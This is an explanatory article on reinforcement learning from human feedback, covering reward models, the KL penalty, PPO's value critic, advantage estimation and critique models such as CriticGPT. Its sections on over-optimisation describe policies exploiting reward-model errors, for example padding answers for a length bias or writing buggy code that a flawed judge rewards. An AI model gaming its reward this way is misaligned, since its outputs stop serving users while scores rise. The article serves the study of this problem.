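# Reward models, critics and critiques in reinforcement learning from human feedback

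## What RLHF trains, and the two things called a critic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*) across a very large body of text. Pretraining yields a model that continues documents, which is different from answering questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had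 RLHF and related training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many of these choices into a quantity that a training algorithm can maximise.

The modern form of RLHF began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward from those picks, and the agent trained to maximise that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models,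 at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, and named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same method, with slight changes to the data collection.

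### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's recipe is still the one to learn first, because later recipes mostly add stages to it. The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in), and the pretrained model learned to imitate those answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests and good replies.

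Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers written by models. Ranking is quicker than writing, and it can be used even when the contractor could not have written the best answer unaided. But the rankings are noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The developers use these rankings to train a *reward model*. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer, which picks tokens, replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.

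The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage uses no human labels, so the contractors' preferences affect the policy only to the extent that the reward model has captured them.

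Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on relatively little text like what the policy would write late in training. Christiano and colleagues had kept collecting comparisons while their agents learned, and reported that this stopped the agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

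### The four models of classic PPO

During that last stage the policy is not alone in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) puts the minimum at four models.

| Model | Takes in | Gives out | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A prompt | An answer, token by token | Learns |
| Reference model | The prompt and the policy's answer | The probability it would itself have given each token | Frozen |
| Reward model | The prompt and the finished answer | One number | Frozen |
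| Value critic | The prompt and the answer so far | At each token, a prediction of the reward the policy can expect at the end | Learns |

*ReaL* (2024) breaks one round of training into six calls on these models. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reference model, the reward model and the value critic each take the prompts and answers as input and return their numbers. Then the policy and the value critic each update their parameters for the next round. The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion policy, partly because training reward models at the larger size could be unstable. *HybridFlow* (2024) mentions the opposite arrangement, a 7-billion policy with a reward model and a value critic of 70 billion each.

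The reference model is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Its probabilities are used to compute a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's reward for moving away from where it started. Without a penalty like this, the policy can over-optimise, meaning that its score keeps rising after its answers have stopped getting better.

PPO uses a value critic as well as a reward model because the reward model's scale has no natural zero. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all of the model's predicted preferences unchanged. A reward of 10, the example in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is good or bad only relative to an expected reward, which the value critic predicts. PPO makes an answer that scores 10 less likely if the critic predicted 12, and more likely if it predicted 7. The difference between the actual and predicted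 reward is the *advantage*, which sets the direction and size of the policy's update.

A value critic can be a separate copy of the language model or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a small output layer attached to the policy. Either way, it has to keep learning during RLHF, because the expected reward changes as the policy changes. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on a family of open language models, describes warming up the value critic for 20 training steps before training the policy. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs with the reward model's parameters. The value critic learns to predict the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, rather than the quality of the answer, so even a perfectly accurate one reproduces the reward model's mistakes.

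### One answer, two critics

"Critic" in this first sense comes from older work in reinforcement learning, where an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates how well things will go from there. The second sense is closer to ordinary English. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a language model trained to read a question and an answer and write comments on what is wrong with the answer, each attached to a quoted passage. A model of this kind is a *critique model*. Papers on RLHF use "critic" for both kinds, often without clarification.

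An example from the CriticGPT paper keeps them apart. A user wants a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer was correct, and a contractor then edited it to plant a bug:

```python
# original
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# with the bug
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original creates n separate empty lists, while the edited version creates one empty list and n references to it. The two results look identical when printed until someone adds an item to the first list. The other lists then stay empty in the original, but the item appears in all of them in the edited version.

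Suppose a policy in training writes the buggy version. The reward model reads the request and the whole function and returns only a score, −0.8. (The numbers here are invented.) A correct function with an insulting comment might also have scored −0.8, so the score alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

The value critic returns a number at every token. For example, it might return 0.5 after `def n_lists(n):`, 0.5 again after `return`, and −0.7 after `[[]] * n`. The drop shows roughly where the problem is but doesn't explain what is wrong. The training algorithm uses these numbers directly to compute the update, and no person is meant to read them.

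The critique model returns a sentence. The contractor who planted the bug described it the way a good critique would, writing "This creates multiple references to the same list" and warning that editing one element changes all the lists. A critique model that catches the bug writes a similar comment beside the quoted `[[]] * n`. One that misses it may still criticize something else. In the paper's illustration, one critique is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive, which is reasonable but doesn't help find the bug.

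The two also work at different points in the pipeline. PPO uses the value critic in the last stage. CriticGPT helps people check answers, so it fits most naturally in the comparison stage, before the reward model exists. Other designs put critiques inside the reward model or in front of the policy. The two are also easy to confuse because McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT by RLHF. Contractors ranked critiques, a reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO tuned the critique model using the reward model's scores. In that run the critique model is the policy, and PPO in its classic form trains a value critic alongside it to predict, at each token, how well the critique will score.

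### What still needs human feedback in 2026

A computer can check a function like `n_lists` by running it, without a learned judge, and much of the field has moved toward this kind of check. A *verifiable reward* comes from a rule, such as a matching final answer in mathematics or a passed test in programming, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is called RLVR. According to Lambert, the name dates from the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, made the method popular. He now describes RLHF as one part of post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining), with supervised fine-tuning and RLVR as the other main parts, and says most new work on methods is in RLVR and reasoning.

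A rule-based program gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the policy can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that developers should make a task verifiable whenever they can.

Rule-based rewards can miss errors too. Both versions of the function pass a test that checks whether `n_lists(3)` equals a list of three empty lists. To catch the bug, someone has to think of writing a test that changes one list and checks whether the others change. With a verifiable reward, people exercise their judgement when they write the test, and a mistake in it can persist for the whole training run.

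The larger limit is that many tasks have no test. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives judging scientific work and coming up with research ideas as examples, and *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that rules mostly can't cover open-ended helpfulness. Lambert emphasizes style. A reply to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow can recommend practice and sleep either curtly or kindly. The advice is sound either way, so only a preference separates the two replies. Such requests were common in the InstructGPT data, where open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts from OpenAI's customers, against about 18% for classification and question answering. That was in 2022, before coding agents became widespread, so the mix may well be different today.

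Recent recipes use both kinds of reward. The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined reasoning problems that could be checked by a rule with reward models for general preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, coding and human preferences. For the preference stage, the developers collected no new human labels and used an existing, publicly available reward model. They excluded agentic and instruction-following prompts from that stage because the model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. Even on the remaining prompts, they found that a higher score did not always mean a better response.

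Some developers try a middle way with rubrics. They break "a good answer" into explicit criteria, have a language model check each one, and combine the results into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking. Lambert says the leading laboratories have not released full details of their recipes, so how they divide their training between these kinds of reward is not public.

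### How a judge's error reaches the policy

Wherever a learned model does the judging, its mistakes can reach the policy by two routes.

One problem is a wrong reward. Suppose the reward model favours compact code and gives the buggy `[[]] * n` a score of 1.1, against 0.8 for the correct version. PPO will then train the policy to write the bug, and more training will reinforce it. Nothing else in the loop corrects this, since the value critic learns to predict 1.1 and the KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting policy, good or bad. The mistake may well have begun with the contractors who ranked the answers, if they overlooked the shared list. A critique model can help contractors catch such bugs, but it can also report an invented bug, which may lead a contractor to abandon a correct judgement.

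The other route is credit given to the wrong tokens. Here the reward model correctly gives the correct function 0.8, but PPO relies on the value critic to divide the credit among tokens. Suppose the value critic predicted 0.3 at the start of the function and then, for no good reason, 1.5 just before `for _ in range(n)`. Subtracting each prediction from the reward gives the opening tokens an advantage of 0.5 and the later ones an advantage of -0.7, so this update makes the policy less likely to write the words that keep the lists separate. How much of this error remains after averaging over many answers depends on how the algorithm computes the advantage. A developer who checked only the rewards in such a run would not find the problem.

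## Reward models: from human comparisons to a score

Contractors say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model has to produce a number for one answer on its own, although no contractor ever supplied such a number. The usual way across this gap is older than language models. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one beats another depend only on the difference between their strengths. In a reward model the strength is the score $r$ that the network outputs for a prompt and an answer:

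$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. Then $e^{2}$ is 7.39, $e^{1}$ is 2.72, and the model's probability that a contractor prefers A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the contractor's choice. If the contractor chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31. Each training step changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the response the contractor rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The push is therefore strongest when the model confidently predicted the wrong choice.

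Since only the gap between scores matters, Ouyang and colleagues could shift theirs after training so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

Each ranking of four to nine answers gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same answer could appear in up to eight pairs. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. It also took less computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

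### When raters disagree

The Bradley-Terry loss can use disagreement among contractors, because the split in their choices determines which score gap minimizes the average loss. If 73 of 100 contractors prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.0 above B's. If all 100 prefer A, a wider gap always lowers the loss. A majority vote discards this information, because splits of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 become the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore trains on four public datasets with several annotations per pair and uses the actual split as the target. With only one label per pair, the model has to learn the split from other, similar pairs.

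Labellers often disagree. A second group of InstructGPT contractors, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time, close to the first group's 73%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summaries. Labellers in that project chose the best of four texts, so guessing would have matched 25% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that public datasets contain inconsistent labels, whether people or language models produced them, and that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement.

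InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors left out of training with 69.6%. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the highest accuracy a model could reach depends on how their disagreement was spread across pairs of responses. If contractors were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, no model could beat 73%. If every pair split them 84 to 16, two contractors would still agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. So up to about 11 points of the reward model's error could come from the model itself rather than from disagreement among contractors, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out how many.

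### The KL penalty in numbers

During reinforcement learning the policy maximises the score minus a charge for drifting from the reference model:

$$R = r(x,y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and an answer has a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5, which means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The penalty is 0.5, so the reward is 1.5. Another answer to the same prompt with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 1 would get a higher reward of 1.7.

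The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in units called nats. The KL divergence is also the usual measure of how far a policy has moved during training.

### Over-optimisation, measured

Measuring how far a policy can be optimised before the reward model's score becomes meaningless would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's reward model of 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train *proxy* reward models of between 3 million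 and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n has a formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 60,000 answers costs about 10 nats. With distance $d$ defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

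$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The gold score starts at zero by definition. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast it rises at first and $\beta$ is how fast the gains shrink, and each method has its own fitted values. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-n curve gives 0.9 at distance 1 and 2.1 at distance 3. It peaks at 2.5 at distance 5, then falls to 2.1 at distance 7 and returns to its starting value of zero at distance 10.

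Those coefficients are illustrative. A distance of 5 is 25 nats, which would require choosing among roughly 200 billion answers. The largest run by Gao and colleagues reached a distance of about 3.2. If $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be only 1.0 high and come at a distance of 2, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment with 60,000.

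Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and could be optimized further before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be inferred from the other.

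Although a KL penalty is standard practice, runs with the penalty had no better gold score than runs without it at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The gold score falls, rather than levelling off, only if the proxy goes wrong in places its training data didn't cover. Independent random error would not be enough. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would keep rising at half the rate of the proxy score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen this in other InstructGPT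 experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

Collecting fresh comparisons during the run should help with this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues derived from their curve that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this.

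### What later studies add

The 2022 curves came from GPT-3 models and a single family of proxies, but later work has supported them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that a policy improved and then got worse when trained against a reward model that reasons in text before it judges.

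The 2022 paper had no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified setting the true qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

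where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy may move. The second comes from what the data can reveal: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of $\ln N$. Nothing is known about the other answers, so choosing among them gains nothing on average.

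The second limit rises very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form, although the square root fit better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. The tests used no human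 raters and no policy trained by reinforcement learning. The second optimisation method only imitated such a policy by reweighting sampled answers.

They also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's true preference. They found the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so labels flipped mostly where two answers were close in quality, and each flip was independent of the others. The result is reassuring about this kind of error, which tends to cancel out as data accumulates.

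Errors that raters share do not average out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors favour long answers and the reward model learns to add 0.3 for every hundred words. A 200-word answer worth 1.0 then scores 1.6, while a padded 500-word answer worth 0.5 scores 2.0. More labels from the same contractors would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise. The KL penalty may not help much either. With a coefficient of 0.1, it cancels the padded answer's lead of 0.4 only if that answer's log-ratio is at least 4 higher than the short one's.

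An obvious fix is to subtract a length penalty from the score. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not cure over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. In the same study, smaller models and models held to a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Developers can also only correct for a bias they already know about, and a single score doesn't show why a response received it. This is one argument for reward models that write a critique before they judge.

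### Why accuracy does not settle it

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the labels. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them, because the advantage of an answer is its score minus the expected score. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes.

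*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on training time that depends on *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over answers sampled from the policy for a given prompt. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

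In an invented example, a policy writes four answers with equal probability, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. One reward model scores them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00. It ranks all six pairs correctly, and its scores have a variance of 0.000125. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. It gets one pair wrong, and its scores have a variance of 0.14, over a thousand times larger. With everything else equal, the theorem's minimum training time is about ten times longer for the model that ranks every pair correctly.

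Multiplying the first model's scores by 30 is not a reliable fix, because reward models' scores are commonly put on the same scale. Scores for answers that the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish at −1 and a masterpiece at +1, can take up most of that scale and leave the answers that matter for training bunched together.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They used an established reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its labels, varying how many training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

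| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

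Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models, even though the squeezed reward ranked answers perfectly. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative sign is largely due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to show that an accurate reward model can still lead to slow learning, and they say that accuracy does not always correlate negatively. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, though this is based on only six reward models.

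Accuracy matters more as training goes on. Over longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but this did not carry over to the true reward. The best of the four also differed between policies, as another theorem in the paper predicts, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's.

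Best-of-n should be different, since it picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Benchmark results fit this. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with results from both best-of-n and PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results.

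The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests before PPO. A very low benchmark score for the reward model predicted a poor result, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same average, near the 60.3 of a version trained directly on the comparisons.

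Some top-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They were built on a different starting model from the policy's, such as one based on Llama Instruct used to train a Tülu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one on their own starting model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. Low reward variance may partly explain these results, since a reward model from another family could give the policy's typical answers similar scores, but the PPO comparison does not isolate the cause.

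Other work also finds that general benchmarks poorly predict how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation for RewardBench 2 as well, while accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted results much better. For reward models that write critiques, *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after RLHF. A developer choosing a reward model for PPO would therefore do better to sample the policy's answers to its training prompts, then check how well the reward model ranks them and how widely its scores vary.

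## The value critic in PPO and how its errors reach the policy

Even a reward model that ranks answers well and spreads its scores widely returns only one number for an answer of several hundred tokens. PPO adjusts the probability of each token, so it needs a number for each one. Giving every token the same number, such as the reward minus the average reward for that prompt, would credit a mistake in an ultimately correct answer as much as the step that corrected it. It would also penalize sound early steps whenever the last line was wrong. These errors cancel only over a great many answers. Dividing a late reward among the decisions that led to it is the *credit assignment* problem, and PPO uses the value critic to solve it.

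### From predictions to advantages

The reward that the policy can expect from a partly written answer is that answer's *value*. $V(s_t)$ stands for the critic's estimate of it just before token $t$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Take an answer of three tokens that ends with a reward of 1, and suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. (The example leaves out the KL penalty.)

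The *temporal-difference error* of a token is the change in the prediction once the policy has written it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token. Nothing follows the last token, so its error is the reward minus the critic's last prediction. The three errors here are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The general formula also multiplies $V(s_{t+1})$ by a discount factor, which developers commonly set to 1 for language models.

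Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out how to turn these errors into advantages while teaching simulated robots to run. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) gives each token its own error plus the errors of all later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

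With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token's advantage is 0.1. The second token's is 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.395, and the first token's is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.395, or about 0.475.

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. With $\lambda = 0$, each advantage depends only on the immediate change in the prediction.

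### Bias against variance

Suppose the critic's values of 0.5 and 0.6 are exactly right. The first token then raised the chance of a reward from 50% to 60%, so its true advantage is 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, its estimated advantage is 0.1 every time the policy writes it. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 0.5 in the 60% of answers that go on to succeed and −0.5 in the 40% that fail. The average is still 0.1, but the estimate from any single answer depends mostly on which tokens happen to follow. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces this variance.

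Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.4 after the first token instead of 0.6. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is −0.1 every time, so PPO makes a good token less likely, and collecting more answers doesn't correct the error. With $\lambda = 1$, the wrong prediction doesn't affect the first token's advantage. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the error has a weight of 0.05 and lowers the advantage by 0.01.

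The wrong prediction still changes the advantage of the second token, which is measured from that prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, this error adds noise but no bias, because it shifts the advantage by the same amount whichever token the policy picks next. Suppose the policy picks X 60% of the time and Y 40%, and the error adds 0.2 to the advantage of both. PPO pushes X up in proportion to 0.2 × 0.4 when the policy picks X, and down in proportion to 0.2 × 0.6 when it picks Y. Weighted by how often each happens, both pushes come to 0.048, so they cancel on average.

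With $\lambda = 1$, the mistaken prediction of 1.5 in the middle of the `n_lists` function causes one update to lower the probability of the correct words, but many other updates restore it. With a lower $\lambda$, the prediction also raises the advantages of the earlier tokens that led to the overrated position, and this error does not average out over updates.

Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise, since an algorithm with biased advantages can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Noise becomes a bigger problem when each update uses few answers. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found over more than 1,200 training runs that PPO generally performed best at small batch sizes. At larger batch sizes, GRPO, which has no value critic, often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's predictions.

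### What the policy and the critic minimise

PPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. To keep it from moving too far on old data, PPO maximises a clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the common value $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability rises above 1.2 times the old one, and a token with a negative advantage contributes none once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old one. The minimum ensures that clipping doesn't block corrections. For example, a token with a positive advantage that has become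 less likely still contributes its full gradient. A critic error large enough to flip the sign of an advantage therefore reverses the direction of the update and changes which limit applies.

The critic's own loss is a squared error:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V(s_t)-\hat{G}_t\right)^2, \qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the target $\hat{G}_t$ is the final reward at every token, so the errors in the three-token answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.14. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets are about 0.975, 0.995 and 1, slightly closer to the critic's earlier predictions, but this makes little difference in such a short answer.

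### Starting from a reward model

Developers often start the value critic as a copy of the reward model, which also reads text and returns a number. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this choice can make training fail on long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, this way on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy fell from the start of training, and the answers became much shorter.

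The rule that checked the answers was unlikely to favour short ones, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages. These were too high, and the earlier the token, the larger the error. A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predicted values rise as the answer gets longer, and each rise adds to the advantage as if the policy had done better than expected.

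This can shorten answers. Suppose the true value is 0 throughout a 1,000-token answer, but the critic's predictions climb steadily from −0.6 to 0. If the policy ends the answer at the first token and gets the average reward of 0, that token's advantage is 0 − (−0.6), or 0.6. If the policy continues, the advantage at the same position is only about 0.012 with $\lambda = 0.95$, because GAE discounts most of the climb. Stopping therefore gets an advantage fifty times as large, even though both choices lead to the same average reward. With $\lambda = 1$, both advantages would be 0.6.

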